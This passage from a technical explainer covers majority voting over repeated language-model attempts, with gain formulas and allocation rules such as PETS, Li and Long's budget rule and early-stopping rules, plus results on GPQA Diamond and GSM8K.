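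Bahuguna's votes over more attempts on GPQA Diamond do not fit this pattern. For both models, about a quarter of the total gain in accuracy came between 32 and 64 attempts, compared with only 6% under a pure 1/√n curve. With 198 questions, chance could explain much of the difference.

### Dividing attempts among questions

Since margins differ, giving every question the same number of attempts is wasteful. For a question with two possible answers, let θ be the probability of the leading one. Going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 attempts raises the probability that the vote finds it by

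(2θ − 1) · C(2m − 1, m) · θ^m (1 − θ)^m

where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m attempts out of 2m − 1. The next table shows where two more attempts help most. Its last column gives an allocation by Li and Long, explained below:

| Leading answer's probability | Gain from 1 to 3 attempts | Gain from 19 to 21 attempts | Li and Long's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 1 |
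| 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.0117 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.0006 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 0.043 | 0.000000005 | 5 |

The first extra attempts help most on fairly easy questions. Later ones help most on questions where the top two answers are closer in probability, but extra attempts help little at any point when those answers are almost tied.

PETS allocates attempts across questions to maximise the average probability that a vote finds the model's leading answer. If all the questions are available in advance, it keeps an estimate of each question's answer probabilities and makes the next attempt at the question with the largest potential gain. If questions arrive one at a time, it first uses a small set of training questions to set the number of attempts for each difficulty group, always adding attempts where they help most. It then makes four attempts at each new question and uses the pattern of agreement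 among the answers to assign the question to a group.

Liu and colleagues measured how many attempts it took to match the result of a 64-attempt vote on every question. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, PETS needed 2,580 attempts in total when it had all the questions in advance, and equal allocation needed 10,393. Equal allocation needs so many because it must give every question as many attempts as the question with the closest vote requires. Accuracy differed much less. With 2,580 attempts, PETS scored 82.5% and equal allocation 81.5%. On questions where a wrong answer leads the vote, PETS only reaches that wrong answer in fewer attempts.

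Li and Long's rule aims for accuracy instead. It gives a question

max( 1, (1/s) ln(As/λ) )

attempts if the right answer leads, where s is the error exponent, A is the number of wrong answers, and λ sets the total budget. All other questions get one attempt. The rule minimises the exponential bound on the average error, and at the optimum one more attempt would lower the bound by the same amount, λ, on every question that gets more than one. The table uses λ = 0.01 and assumes that the leading answer is right.

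Applying this rule exactly requires knowing which answers are right. Li and Long's practical version first makes three attempts at each question and treats the most common answer as right. On 659 GSM8K questions with Qwen2.5-7B, it made 42 errors with an average of 8.2 attempts per question, compared with 44 errors for nine attempts each. With a target of five attempts per question, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for equal allocation, because the first three attempts used most of the budget.

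A simpler rule stops when one answer leads by three votes, or after nine attempts. Across all 1,319 GSM8K questions, it made 93 errors, compared with 89 for a 17-attempt vote, and used about a fifth as many tokens. It works because the odds that the leader is the more probable answer depend only on its lead in votes, not on the number of attempts. If two answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and attempts are unlimited, the less probable one gets three votes ahead first with probability 1/(1 + 4³), or about 1.5%.

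Bahuguna tested a rule that makes eight attempts and continues to 64 only if fewer than three quarters of the eight agree. Its accuracy was within 0.15 percentage points of a full 64-attempt vote, and it used 63% as many attempts for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. But the rule did not detect the questions on which voting makes a correct answer less likely. Someone who knew the best number of attempts for each question could have gained perhaps 10 to 14 percentage points over a single attempt, while full voting gained about 3 to 4.
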